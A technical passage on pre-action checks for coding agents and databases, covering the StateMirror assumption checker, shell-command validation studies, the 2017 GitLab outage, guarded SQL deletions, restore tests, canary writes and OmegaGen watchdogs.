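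This test and the Terraform one would also have protected the backups, which the action could affect in both cases. The developer in the September case admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. `git status` shows any uncommitted work, and `git ls-remote` shows which commit the remote holds. Running both commands would have taken about a second and shown that the files on that disk were the only current copy.

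A table like this one makes choosing tests look easier than it is, because the right test is easy to name after reading how a disaster happened. Nobody knows how many other tests a team would have had to write to have these ready. Still, the tests that would have worked are quite general. A team could check that a destination exists, that paths stay inside a folder, that a preview contains nothing from production and that a database carries the expected label without having foreseen any of these incidents.

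### Working out the facts from the call

A person chose each of those tests, but a program can choose some of them because a command's text shows many of its assumptions. StateMirror, a checker from Shan and colleagues, does this for coding agents and compares a call's assumptions with the state of the system.

Suppose an agent proposes to run a Python script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`. StateMirror first converts the call to a standard form containing the command, its arguments, the current folder and, if available, the script's source code. It then parses the code and extracts *predicates*, which are statements that must be true for the call to work. Two of the predicates here are that Python can import a package called `dvc` and that this package defines `DVC`. For a call that reads a file, the predicate is that the file exists, and for one that creates a file, it is that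 the parent folder exists.

Next, StateMirror tests each predicate with a read-only probe of the live workspace. It finds the `dvc` package but nothing in it called `DVC`, so the second predicate is false. It reports which predicate failed, and the agent can correct the import before running anything.

StateMirror allows calls when it is uncertain. If a path depends on a value that the program computes only when it runs, StateMirror leaves the predicate out. If a probe can't settle whether a predicate is true, StateMirror allows the call and records the uncertainty. This suits a checker meant to catch calls that would mostly fail anyway, but it is a poor default before an irreversible deletion. The Python line for Atlassian's script instead stops if the lookup returns nothing.

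Shan and colleagues studied 4,398 recorded runs and found false assumptions in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three more steps and 22,400 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In 30.3% of the episodes, the agent never successfully retried what it had attempted.

The checker was also compared with three AI models acting as judges on the 2,508 labelled actions. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of faulty calls caught.

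| Method | Precision | Share of faulty calls caught | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.50 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.73 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 14.51 s |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 16.80 s |
| Extract the predicates and call them all false | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |

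The judges look worse here than they would in practice. Of the 2,508 actions, 56% were faulty, so a rule that flagged every action would have scored an F1 of about 0.72 and beaten all three models. The judges also worked from a summary of the project and couldn't look anything up. The comparison mostly shows that looking up the facts works better than guessing, even when a strong model does the guessing. The difference in speed is harder to discount, because a 17-second check before every call would be far too slow.

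StateMirror missed 390 faulty calls. In 288 of them, it failed to work out from the call's code, command line or files what the call assumed. Choosing which statements to check is also the hard part for people. Only 13 misses came from the probes, so once the checker had the right statement, it could nearly always find out whether that statement was true.

Checking more packages didn't help much either. By default, StateMirror tests only the packages that a script imports directly. When Shan and colleagues extended the check to the packages that those import, it caught five more faulty calls but raised five more false alarms. Extending it by another level caught eight more faulty calls than the default but raised eleven more false alarms.

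The live trial replayed 79 runs in which the checker had found a fault, stopping each at the faulty call and then letting the agent continue with the checker switched on. The checker blocked a call only if the false statement concerned something the call needed, such as the file it was about to read. Average time per task fell by 15.8%, from 739 seconds to 623, and token use fell by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of 79 tasks with the checker and the same number without it.

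That would be expected if most of the blocked calls would have failed with an error anyway. The time saving is also smaller across all work than in these 79 runs, which came from a pool of 475. If the other runs take about as long, the saving over the whole pool is under 3%.

The same limit would probably have meant that StateMirror failed to prevent the Gemini CLI disaster. Its usual rule for a call that writes a new file requires only that the parent folder exists. A move to a folder that was never created satisfies this rule, because the command can treat the missing folder's name as a file name and still run. The check needed to confirm that the destination was itself a folder, which the agent's plan required but the command didn't.

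### Exact tests and inexact ones

StateMirror rarely raises false alarms in ordinary use. In one live test on 385 tasks, it checked 3,829 actions and gave 50 warnings, and 46 of the actions it warned about then failed immediately. Althoubi shows why a similar checker can do much worse.

Althoubi collected 1,986 valid shell commands from a public guide to command-line tools, then altered them to make 7,944 invalid ones. Together, the 9,930 commands covered 482 programs. The invalid commands contained four kinds of error in equal numbers: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, a long option (such as `--verbose`) that the program doesn't have, and a short option (such as `-v`) that it doesn't have.

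The checker ran three tests on each command. It used the shell to parse the command without running it, looked for the program on the computer, and compared each option with a list taken from the program's help text and manual. Together the tests caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and stopped 10.0% of the valid ones.

All of the false alarms came from the option test, which wrongly rejected 198 valid commands because it didn't find their options in the documentation. A help text only describes a program, often incompletely, so an option missing from it may still work. The syntax and program tests raised no false alarms because they check the shell and the computer directly. The shell's parser determines which syntax is valid, and a computer can't run a program that isn't on it.

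Althoubi reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.0% by having the checker abstain on the most ambiguous options, those with one dash and several letters. In `tar -xzf`, for example, `-xzf` stands for three options. The checker caught as many invalid commands as before, but only because none of the artificial errors had this form. Real agents presumably make some errors of this form, which the checker would now miss.

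The two exact tests caught half of the invalid commands. That figure also comes from the study's design, because Althoubi had made half of the errors by inventing program names or breaking syntax, and the tests caught all of those. If real agents seldom invent a program but often misremember an option, the exact tests would catch far less than half. The study has little evidence about which errors real agents make, since it tried only 42 commands written by a Claude model and all were valid.

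This last result matters for the false alarms. In Althoubi's collection 80% of the commands were invalid, so nearly every alarm was correct. An agent at work writes mostly valid commands. Using the symbols from the cost calculation, let *p* be the share of commands that are invalid, *s* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p \cdot s}{p \cdot s + (1-p) \cdot f}$$

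Suppose 5% of an agent's commands are invalid. Out of 1,000 commands, the check catches about 48 of the 50 invalid ones, and at the 7.0% setting it also stops about 67 of the 950 valid ones. Only 48 of the 115 alarms are real, or about 42%. If 1% of commands are invalid, the figure falls to 12%. Finding no invalid commands among 42 is compatible with any true rate up to about 7%. An agent that receives mostly false alarms will waste steps rewriting good commands, and people who receive them will learn to dismiss them.

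With an exact test, *f* is zero, so every alarm marks a real error, however rare errors are. StateMirror comes close to this because it reports a fault only when a probe confirms that a statement is false, and most of its probes check the files directly.

File edits also differ in how easily they can be checked. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced can be checked for an exact match in the file. An edit by line number includes nothing to compare, which is why a one-line shift did so much undetected damage in Althoubi's tests. Naming the function to replace wasn't safe either. In 12.7% of cases, the edit hit the wrong function because two functions had the same name, even though the file hadn't changed.

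The rate of silent errors also depends on how strictly the program matches the quoted text. Taking the first match when there were several produced silent errors in about 2% of trials. Accepting approximate matches produced them in 2.3% of edits that changed one place in a file and in 39% of edits that changed several. Althoubi therefore built a stricter version that accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single-place edits to files that had shifted or been reindented, compared with 98% for the loose version. The edits and shifts in these trials were also artificial, so the gap between the formats is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

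### Block on exact tests, warn on inexact ones

Althoubi recommends that exact tests block an action and inexact ones only attach a warning. In the shell study, this rule would have blocked no valid commands and attached needless warnings to 7.0% of them. After a warning, the agent can check the manual and go ahead if the option exists.

The rule also applies to the seven kinds of fact, though the same kind can supply both exact and inexact tests. A check can block an action if it finds that an identifier names a site, a path leads outside the project, or a file's hash has changed since the agent read it, because these findings are exact. A limit on the number of files or the age of a backup is inexact because somebody had to guess the limit. Sometimes a better source of information makes an inexact test exact. For example, a database's name is a hint about who owns it, but a tag that the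 owning program wrote when it created the database is close to proof.

Even exact tests have gaps. Althoubi used `which` to look for programs, but it doesn't find aliases and functions that a user has defined in the shell. The shell's parser also rejects commands that are merely unfinished. Althoubi advises treating such cases as uncertain.

A warning alone is too weak for consequential actions. Althoubi's rule fits everyday commands, where a missed error does about as much harm as a false alarm. In the earlier invented example with a $50,000 loss, the check saved an average of $200 each time it ran, and its false alarms would cost only about 35 cents even if it stopped 7% of sound actions instead of 2%. With those figures, an inexact test should hold the action until a more exact test or a person resolves the doubt. A warning would go back to the agent, which may have made the mistake. In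 the September case, a preview showing several times as many files as the old copy contained wouldn't have proved there was an error, but checking would have taken minutes.

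## Checking a database before a write, migration or deletion

An action is easier to check in a database than in a folder of files. A short query can count the rows that a command would affect, and most databases can undo a group of changes until the program that made them confirms them. An agent should first take a few milliseconds to check which server will receive the command and whether anyone could restore the data if the command turned out to be wrong.

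### The right server

GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost its main database on 31 January 2017 because an engineer ran a command on the wrong machine. The company kept the live database on a server called `db1.cluster.gitlab.com` and a standby copy on `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`. Heavy load had broken the copying between them, and restarting it required an empty data directory on the standby. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineer meant to empty that directory but emptied the live one instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but GitLab initially reported that only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left.

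One line at the top of a script would have stopped it:

```bash
[ "$(hostname -f)" = "db2.cluster.gitlab.com" ] || { echo "wrong server: nothing deleted"; exit 1; }
```

Querying the database would have worked less well here. GitLab's database, PostgreSQL, can report whether a server is live or a standby. But an engineer had emptied the standby's directory earlier that evening, so the correct machine had no working database to query.

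When the action is a statement in SQL, the language for querying and changing databases, the database itself can supply the facts:

```sql
SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr(), pg_is_in_recovery();
```

This returns the database's name, the server's network address (blank for a local connection) and whether the server is a standby. The harness compares all three with the values in the task and then reads the environment label stored in the database. It should run these checks in the same transaction as the write, because many systems share connections through a program called a pooler, which can send consecutive transactions to different servers.

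A routine that copies production to a test environment can also rewrite the copied label, so that it doesn't cause false alarms. GitLab's routine already modified the copy by deleting all webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify outside systems, so that a test copy couldn't trigger them by accident.

GitLab responded to the accident partly by changing its command prompts so that engineers could tell servers apart. It chose not to block particular commands, arguing that a safer `rm` would protect against one kind of mistake and leave all the other ways to lose data. That is a good reason to invest in recovery, but a weak reason to skip a one-line check. A coloured prompt also does little for an agent that sends commands through a tool, because the agent may never see it.

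### A backup that somebody has restored

GitLab had several copies of its data, and most of them were useless that night.

| Copy | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's storage service | No export at all |
| Disk snapshots in Microsoft's cloud | Nobody had enabled them for the database servers |
| The standby server | Already wiped |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | Almost 24 hours old |
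| Extra snapshot for the test environment | Six hours old |

The daily export had failed because it used the wrong version of `pg_dump`, PostgreSQL's export program. GitLab's packaging software chose the version by looking at the database's files, but the export ran on an application server that had none, so the software fell back to version 9.2. The database was version 9.6, and `pg_dump` stops with an error when the versions don't match. The scheduled job emailed each error, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they failed an authentication check. No one was responsible for testing the backups, so the failures went unnoticed.

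GitLab restored the six-hour-old snapshot, which existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a load test. Without it, the company would have lost almost a full day's changes. Copying the snapshot from the test environment's slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 user accounts.

A check that required a record of a successful restore would have failed that evening, because a missing record counts as failure. Checks for a configured daily backup job or for error messages would have passed. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's Site Reliability Engineering book, recommends that teams automate restore tests, run them continuously, and raise an alert when the expected sign of success doesn't arrive.

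The scheduled restore test takes the newest backup, restores it to a spare server, counts the rows in the main tables and finds the date of the most recent order. If the tables are full and the date is recent, the job records a pass, along with how long the restore took. The duration matters because a backup that takes a week to restore may be no use to a shop that has to open in the morning. Before an irreversible action, the harness then needs only to read the record:

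```sql
SELECT coalesce(max(finished_at) > now() - interval '2 days', false)
FROM restore_tests
WHERE passed AND database_name = 'shop';
```

The `coalesce` turns a missing record into "false". Without it, the query would return an empty value, which a badly written program might treat as permission. The results table should be on a different server from the data, or the same accident could destroy both.

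Google had practised restoring Gmail from tape many times before February 2011, when it lost a significant amount of users' mail and had to restore it from tape. Its engineers could estimate how long it would take to restore most of the accounts, and they recovered over 99% of the data within that time.

A standby server doesn't count as a backup for this purpose. Google points out that automatic copying sends a mistaken deletion to every replica, probably before anyone can intervene. Even a good backup misses changes made after it, so it is worth taking a fresh snapshot just before a large deletion. Older backups are still useful when damage goes unnoticed for so long that last night's backup contains it too. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved gradual damage that nobody discovered until weeks or months after the faulty software went live.

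### Logical consistency

A database is logically consistent if its contents obey the rules of the business. Three kinds of rule cover much of what a program can test: every reference must point to an existing record, identifiers must be unique, and totals must balance where the business requires it.

A *foreign key* is a column that refers to a row in another table, as when each order holds a customer's number. This query counts orders that belong to no customer:

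```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.id IS NULL;
```

If a designer has declared the foreign key, PostgreSQL refuses to create such orders, and the query should return zero. But many databases lack this declaration. PostgreSQL also lets a designer add a foreign key marked `NOT VALID`, which applies to new rows but leaves existing ones unchecked. And a foreign key can't check a reference to something outside the database, such as the name of a stored photo.

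A database may enforce unique email addresses and still hold both `Ana@example.com` and `ana@example.com`, which the sign-in page treats as the same person. To find these duplicates, the agent can group the rows by lower-case address and list any group with more than one row. For totals, the best test is on an accounting table, because the entries of each transaction should sum to zero. In a shop's database, the agent can compare each order's total with the sum of its line items.

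These queries matter most before a migration, which changes the structure of a database or moves its data elsewhere. A migration that adds a rule may fail halfway through if existing rows break that rule. A migration that joins orders to customers can also drop every order that has no customer, without raising an error.

Old databases usually contain some faults. If 14 orders have had no customer since 2019, a check that allows none will block every action, and someone will soon switch it off. Recording the 14 as a baseline and stopping only if the number rises works better. If the number suddenly jumps, say to 200,000, another job is probably halfway through or has gone wrong, so it is a bad time to start a migration.

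### Physical consistency

Logical checks depend on the database returning every row it should, which a damaged disk or a software fault can prevent. PostgreSQL uses indexes to find rows quickly, and if an index omits some rows, a count that uses it will be too low. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* for version 19 describe a fault in an optional type of index for network addresses that can leave rows out of query results. Because of such a fault, an agent deleting files that seem to have no matching row could delete files that customers still use.

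The first of PostgreSQL's two main defences is a *data checksum*, a number computed from the contents of each page (a fixed-size block that stores rows). PostgreSQL updates the checksum when it writes the page and verifies it each time it reads the page. credativ (2025), a database consultancy, explains that this catches both altered bits and pages written to the wrong place, and reports that checksums usually reduce performance by less than 2%. They can't catch an error that occurs in memory before the page reaches the disk, because PostgreSQL then computes a correct checksum of the wrong contents. PostgreSQL also doesn't verify pages that are never read.

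*Data Checksums*, in the PostgreSQL 19 manual, states that checksums are on by default. They were off by default before version 18, so an older installation may lack them. Upgrading doesn't necessarily add them, since PostgreSQL's upgrade program requires the old and new installations to have matching settings. The command `SHOW data_checksums` shows within milliseconds whether they are on. Turning them on requires taking the database offline. Some articles from earlier in 2026 say that version 19 can turn them on while the database is running, but PostgreSQL's developers withdrew that feature in September, before the final release (PostgreSQL, 2026).

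The second defence is `pg_amcheck`, a program that checks tables and indexes for damage. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_amcheck*, it covers tables, the side tables that hold very long values, sequences, stored query results and B-tree indexes, the ordinary type. It silently skips everything else, so a clean result doesn't show that other types of index are undamaged. The skipped types include GIN indexes, which are used for searching text. In August PostgreSQL (2026) warned that some users might have to take extra steps after an update because of a problem with building GIN indexes.

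Two options make the program more useful before a deletion. `--heapallindexed` confirms that every row of a table appears in the index, and `--checkunique` looks for duplicates in an index that should have none. Neither stops other programs from writing. But `--parent-check` and `--rootdescend` block inserts, updates and deletions while they run, so an agent shouldn't use them on a live database during the day. It also shouldn't add `--install-missing`, which changes the database by installing an extension.

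In Microsoft's SQL Server, the command `DBCC CHECKDB` checks a database's space allocation, then every table and indexed view, and then the catalogue that describes them, according to Microsoft's *DBCC CHECKDB (Transact-SQL)*. On a running database, it reads from an internal snapshot so that its data stays consistent while other programs keep using the database, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot database consistency errors reported by DBCC CHECKDB*. The `PHYSICAL_ONLY` option makes the check quicker by limiting it to the kind of damage that faulty hardware causes, according to Stedman's *DBCC CHECKDB Options*.

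The command does not validate tables that SQL Server keeps in memory. For these, Microsoft's current manual, *DBCC CHECKDB (Transact-SQL)*, recommends backing up regularly and testing the backups. The command also accepts an option called `REPAIR_ALLOW_DATA_LOSS`. An agent that finds an error and reruns the check with this option could destroy data, so the harness should permit only the read-only forms of the command.

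A check can fail for reasons other than database damage. According to Microsoft, a large check can reach a limit of the Windows file system and stop with an operating-system error. The harness should record that result as "unknown".

All these tools can pass a database full of wrong information. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong 10,000 customers, the checksums for the remaining rows will still be valid.

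### A guarded deletion

Suppose an online shop has 600,000 customer accounts, and a manager asks an agent to delete those whose owners haven't logged in for two years. The manager expects about 1,200 deletions. The agent reasonably treats an empty login date as "never logged in". But last spring the shop moved most customers to a new sign-in system, which records logins in another table and leaves the old column empty, so the agent's condition matches 480,000 accounts.

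The harness wraps the deletion in a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';
SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '30s';
DO $$
DECLARE n bigint;
BEGIN
  DELETE FROM accounts
  WHERE last_login IS NULL OR last_login < now() - interval '2 years';
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n NOT BETWEEN 1000 AND 1400 THEN
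    RAISE EXCEPTION 'expected about 1200 accounts, matched %: nothing deleted', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
COMMIT;
```

The first `BEGIN` opens the transaction. The `DELETE` removes the matching rows, but other sessions still see them. `GET DIAGNOSTICS` then stores the number of rows removed in `n`. Because 480,000 is outside the expected range, the program raises an error. The error cancels the transaction, so PostgreSQL treats the final `COMMIT` as a rollback and all 480,000 accounts remain. If the condition had matched 1,187 accounts, the `COMMIT` would have made the deletion permanent.

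Running `SELECT count(*)` with the same condition first finds the problem without deleting or locking any rows, and it gives the agent a number to report. The guard in the transaction is still necessary because the data can change between the count and the deletion.

The range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. If no accounts match, the job may have already run, or the condition may contain a typo. Both limits can be rough, since a count of 480,000 is 400 times too high and would still fall outside them.

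A count also can't detect when a query matches the expected number of accounts but the wrong ones. To catch that, the harness needs to check the matched accounts themselves, for example that none has placed an order in the past two years. This check would have caught the shop's mistake without anyone having to predict how many accounts would match.

When nobody knows how many records an operation should affect, a limit on the percentage of the table can replace the expected number. Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* describes engineers monitoring the percentage of records that each run of a batch job changed. In this example, the manager's estimate is 0.2% of accounts and the agent's condition matches 80%, so even a crude limit of 5% would have stopped the operation.

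The agent may not need to delete anything immediately. Google uses *soft deletion*, in which the program marks a row as deleted and hides it, and another job removes it later. Common delays run from 15 to 60 days, and Google finds that people notice most data problems within 60 days. Google also reports that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who were working on deletion code, especially in batch jobs, in a system they didn't know well, and an agent new to a codebase is in much the same position.

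### Where the guard can fail

The row count covers only the table named in the command. A foreign key can carry the rule `ON DELETE CASCADE`, which tells the database to delete every row that refers to a deleted one. Removing 1,200 accounts might then remove 90,000 orders as well, and PostgreSQL would still report 1,200. This query lists the tables directly at risk:

```sql
SELECT conrelid::regclass FROM pg_constraint
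WHERE confrelid = 'accounts'::regclass AND confdeltype = 'c';
```

Those tables may have their own cascades, so the search has to continue from each of them. Inside the transaction, the harness can then count the rows in every affected table before and after the `DELETE` and roll back if any count drops by more than expected.

Automatic commits are more dangerous for agents than for people. Most database clients make each statement permanent as soon as it finishes unless a transaction is open. If an agent sends `BEGIN`, `DELETE` and `ROLLBACK` as separate tool calls, and the tool opens a new connection for each, the `DELETE` runs outside any transaction and takes effect at once. The `ROLLBACK` then does nothing. The shop's example avoids this because the deletion and the comparison are in a single `DO` statement, which fails as a whole.

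Some commands commit by themselves even inside a transaction. In MySQL and Oracle, dropping or altering a table first commits all earlier changes in the transaction. PostgreSQL can roll back a dropped table, but it doesn't allow a few commands, such as `DROP DATABASE`, inside a transaction. The agent has to check before running any command that can't be rolled back.

Checking inside the transaction makes other users wait longer, because PostgreSQL locks each deleted row until the transaction ends. Anyone who tries to update one of those accounts, or place an order from it, has to wait. The wait is short if a program compares two numbers, but it might last for minutes if the agent stops to think about the result or asks a person. In the shop's case, that would affect most of the customers. So the program should roll back first, report the count, and run the deletion again if someone approves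 it. The two timeouts in the example limit how long the deletion waits for other people's locks and how long the statement can run.

A rollback restores only what is in the database. A *trigger* is code that the database runs when a row changes, and it may send an email, call a payment service or write to another server. If deleting an account triggers a farewell message, 480,000 customers could receive one even though their deletions were rolled back. A safer design writes the message to a table and lets a separate program send it after the commit.

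Before version 19, a PostgreSQL transaction marked read-only could still change rows on another PostgreSQL server through the `postgres_fdw` extension. Version 19 passes the read-only restriction on to the other server.

### Rehearsing a migration and comparing the copies

A migration can run for hours and touch every row, so it is often impractical to hold it all in one transaction while a program checks the result. It is better to build the new table beside the old one, compare the two, and switch over only if they agree.

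Rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database reveals most problems before the real run. PostgreSQL's standby servers accept only reads, so the rehearsal needs a separate copy that accepts writes. Last night's backup, restored to a spare server, is ideal, and restoring it also serves as the restore test. The rehearsal shows how long the migration takes, whether old rows break it, and how many rows to expect the real run to change. The copy contains the real identifiers, which Atlassian's staging environment lacked, but it also contains real customers' data, so it needs the same access restrictions as production.

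The rehearsal doesn't reproduce live traffic, so a migration that locks the orders table for ten minutes looks harmless on the spare server, where nobody is placing orders.

Comparing the old and new tables takes one query, run on each:

```sql
SELECT count(*), sum(amount_cents),
       sum(hashtextextended(ROW(id, customer_id, amount_cents)::text, 0))
FROM payments;
```

The first result is the number of payments, and the second is their total amount. The third is a sum of hashes, one for each row converted to text, so the order of the rows doesn't affect it.

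| Fault in the new copy | Count | Sum of amounts | Sum of hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 payments are missing | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| The migration rounded amounts to whole euros | Same | Almost certainly differs | Differs |
| Two payments now belong to each other's customers | Same | Same | Differs |
| An amount was already wrong in the old copy | Same | Same | Same |

Comparing hashes finds more faults than the other checks, but it also raises more false alarms. If one database writes a date as `2026-12-05` and the other as `05/12/2026`, every row's hash will differ even though the dates are the same. PostgreSQL's internal hash function may change between versions, so a comparison across versions or products should use a standard one such as MD5, on text in the same format. If the migration is supposed to change the values, for instance from cents to euros, the query has to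 convert them back before comparing.

When the hashes differ, the agent next computes them for blocks of 10,000 identifiers and looks only inside the blocks whose hashes don't match. This soon narrows the search to the individual rows that differ.

Reading a whole table this way can slow a busy server, so GitLab made its exports from a standby. The comparison can run there too, but a standby may lag behind the live server by seconds, or by hours if copying has broken down. PostgreSQL 19, released in November (PostgreSQL, 2026), adds the command `WAIT FOR LSN`, which makes a session on the standby wait until the standby has caught up to a given point in the log of changes. The program records the live server's position in the log, waits for the standby to reach it, and then runs the comparison.

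### Slow checks on a schedule

These times are rough estimates for a database of about a terabyte. A disk that reads 300 megabytes a second takes nearly an hour to read a terabyte once.

| Check | Rough time | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Server name, database name and environment label | Milliseconds | Just before the action, in the same transaction |
| Age of the last successful restore and last full consistency check | Milliseconds | Just before the action |
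| Search for cascades and triggers | Milliseconds | Just before a deletion |
| Count of matching rows | Milliseconds with a suitable index, minutes without | Just before the action, and again inside it |
| Missing references, duplicates and totals | Seconds to minutes | Before a migration, and every night |
| Comparison of two whole copies | Minutes to hours | Before switching to the new copy |
| `pg_amcheck` or `DBCC CHECKDB` | Minutes to hours | Every night or every week |
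| Full restore test | Hours | Every day if possible |

Like the restore test, the other slow checks run as scheduled jobs. Each job records the database, the time, the result and what it covered. The harness then checks how long ago each check last passed. If a job runs every Sunday, an eight-day limit allows for a late run but not a missed one. SQL Server keeps a record of the last clean `CHECKDB` run, and tools such as Database Health's *CheckDB Advisor* work alongside a report of that run.

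A check run last Sunday can't reveal damage that began on Monday. That risk is usually acceptable for disk faults, which are rare and unrelated to the agent's task. Relying on an earlier check would be a bad way to verify the server's name or the number of matching rows, because either can be wrong in a new way with every command.

Google runs scheduled checks of this kind on a very large scale. Its *data validators* are programs, separate from the software that serves users, that read through stored data and look for broken rules. Gmail has several, and each has found real problems in live data. Most run daily, so developers expect to hear about a new inconsistency within 24 hours. The largest is too slow to run daily, so Google splits its work into 10 to 14 parts and checks one part a day. The last check of a given mailbox may therefore be up to two weeks old. A harness that relied on such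 a validator would have to look up when the part affected by its action was last checked.

Google Drive's validators check that the contents of files match the listings in users' folders. Drive's engineers later extended them to repair mismatches automatically. In 2013 these repairs kept a fault from becoming an emergency in which users' files disappeared, so the engineers could leave it until Monday.

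The validators use a significant portion of Gmail's computing resources and slow the service for users by pushing useful data out of fast memory, so Google limits the rate at which they run. When another storage service's validators could no longer finish within a day, its engineers had to find a more efficient method. Google advises running a lighter check daily to catch the worst disasters and the thorough one less often.

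It also advises teams to validate only rules whose violation would be devastating to users. A validator that is too strict fails after harmless software changes, and engineers give up on validation altogether. The chapter offers no measurements to support this, but the claim fits the arithmetic of false alarms, and a small team has even less time than Google to investigate them. The shop might check three rules each night: every order has a customer, every payment has an order, and the accounts balance.

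## Canary writes and other probes that touch the live system

A successful read doesn't show that a database will accept a write. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) describes an outage of ZooKeeper, a service that distributed programs use to coordinate their work. The server replied "imok" to the health query "ruok", and clients could still read data, but their writes timed out. A network fault had blocked the server while it was sending a copy of its data and holding a lock that the writes needed. An agent that checked the server's health, read a few records and started a migration would have got stuck at the first write.

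Peng Huang and colleagues named this kind of problem *gray failure* in a 2017 paper on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The review *Gray failure* (2017) quotes their definition of it as component failures whose signs are "fairly subtle and thus defy quick and definitive detection". Examples include random packet loss and unreliable disks. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, argue that the key feature is a difference in what each observer can see, so the system's failure detectors may register no fault while applications are having problems.

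Lou and colleagues studied 100 partial failures in five widely used systems. In 48 of them, some function was stuck while the rest of the program kept running. In 71, the trigger was a particular input, environment or fault in another program, which makes such failures hard to find before release. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024) found 20 new bugs of this kind by injecting faults into the latest releases of six well-tested systems.

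### A canary write, step by step

A *canary write* is a small, harmless record that a program writes to a live system and reads back to check that the write path works. Suppose an agent is about to change 50,000 prices through an online shop's product service. The service stores each price in a database, and a queue carries it to the search index that customers use. If the queue has stopped, the service will report success for all 50,000 changes, but customers will still see the old prices.

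1. The harness makes a unique key and logs it before writing anything. With a fixed key, a record left over from yesterday could pass today's test.
2. It puts the record in a reserved namespace, here a category of hidden products that nobody can buy and that sales reports leave out.
3. It writes through the same service and with the same credentials as the real change. Writing straight to the database would bypass the queue.
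4. It reads the record back from the place that matters, which is the search index. In other systems that might be a replica or a partner's copy.
5. It deletes the record through the same service.
6. It confirms that the record has gone from the index too.

```python
key = f"canary-{uuid.uuid4()}"
log.write(key)
try:
    products.put(key, price_cents=4217, hidden=True)
    wait_until(lambda: search.price(key) == 4217, seconds=30)
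finally:
    products.delete(key)
    wait_until(lambda: search.price(key) is None, seconds=30)
```

Here `wait_until` repeats a test and raises an error if it times out, so any failure stops the agent before the first real price change. A write delayed in the queue may still arrive after the deletion, so the harness logs the key first, and a nightly job can then remove anything left behind.

A successful canary write shows only that one small record got through a moment ago. The new prices may still be wrong, and the real writes may take another route. Many systems spread records over several servers according to their keys. If one server in ten is broken, a single canary has a 90% chance of missing it. Thirty canaries with random keys would cut that chance to about 4%, and one canary aimed at each server would be better still. The record should also resemble the real data, because a ten-byte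 canary can't reveal that the service rejects long product descriptions.

A *canary token* is a bait record, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so any use of it reveals an intruder. It has to stay in place, unlike a canary write, which should be gone within a minute. The two need different names, or a clean-up job that searches for "canary" may delete the token.

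### OmegaGen

A canary write tests the path that clients use, but much of a server's work happens in the background, outside that path. Lou and colleagues built OmegaGen, a tool that reads a Java program and generates *watchdogs*. These are small checkers that run inside the live program and repeat its riskiest operations in isolation.

OmegaGen first finds the code that runs continuously, such as a loop that handles requests, and skips one-off jobs such as creating a database. Within that code it keeps the operations that depend most on their surroundings, including file and network access, waiting for locks and allocating memory. It drops arithmetic and sorting, because ordinary tests can check those before release. In ZooKeeper, a function that walks through a tree of records and saves each one shrinks to a single line that saves one record. The remaining code keeps the original order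 of calls, so an alarm points to a place in the real program.

The watchdog needs realistic data, so OmegaGen adds hooks to the main program that pass its current values to the watchdog. If the main program hasn't reached the hook for a check, the watchdog skips that check. Otherwise it runs the operation and raises an alarm if the operation fails, takes more than four seconds or becomes much slower than usual.

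Repeating a live program's riskiest operations could obviously do harm. OmegaGen guards against this in several ways:

- The watchdog works on copies of the program's variables.
- It writes to a test file in the same folder as the real one, so it should meet the same faulty disk.
- By default, it replaces network messages with a simple ping.
- For reads, the main program does the reading and the watchdog receives the saved result. If the main program hangs, the watchdog notices that it has waited too long.

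When Lou and colleagues switched these protections off, they saw crashes and corrupted snapshots. In some cases, a watchdog consumed data meant for the main program, which made the program hang.

They then reproduced 22 real failures in six large systems, taking about a week per failure, and compared the watchdogs with four detectors they had built by hand. The watchdogs caught 20 of the failures, in a median of 4.2 seconds.

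| Detector | Failures caught, of 22 | Highest false-alarm rate in any system |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaGen's watchdogs | 20 | 1.2%, or 0.07% if a second check confirms each alarm |
| Alerts on logs and performance figures | 11 | 9.6% |
| Alerts on memory, disks and threads | 9 | 6.3% |
| Monitoring the responses that clients receive | 7 | Not reported |
| Synthetic requests | 3 | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favours OmegaGen. Seven of the 22 failures came from the study that guided its design, and eight of the 20 catches needed rules written for the particular system. The watchdogs also cut the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%.

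Synthetic requests are the closest equivalent to a canary write. They never raised a false alarm, so a failed canary is a good reason to stop. They caught only three failures, so a passed canary is weak evidence that the whole system is healthy, but a canary before an action only has to show that the action's own path works. The synthetic requests called functions inside the server, which may be why they missed the ZooKeeper outage. A canary sent the way clients send their writes would presumably have timed out as theirs did.

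### Later work on silent failures

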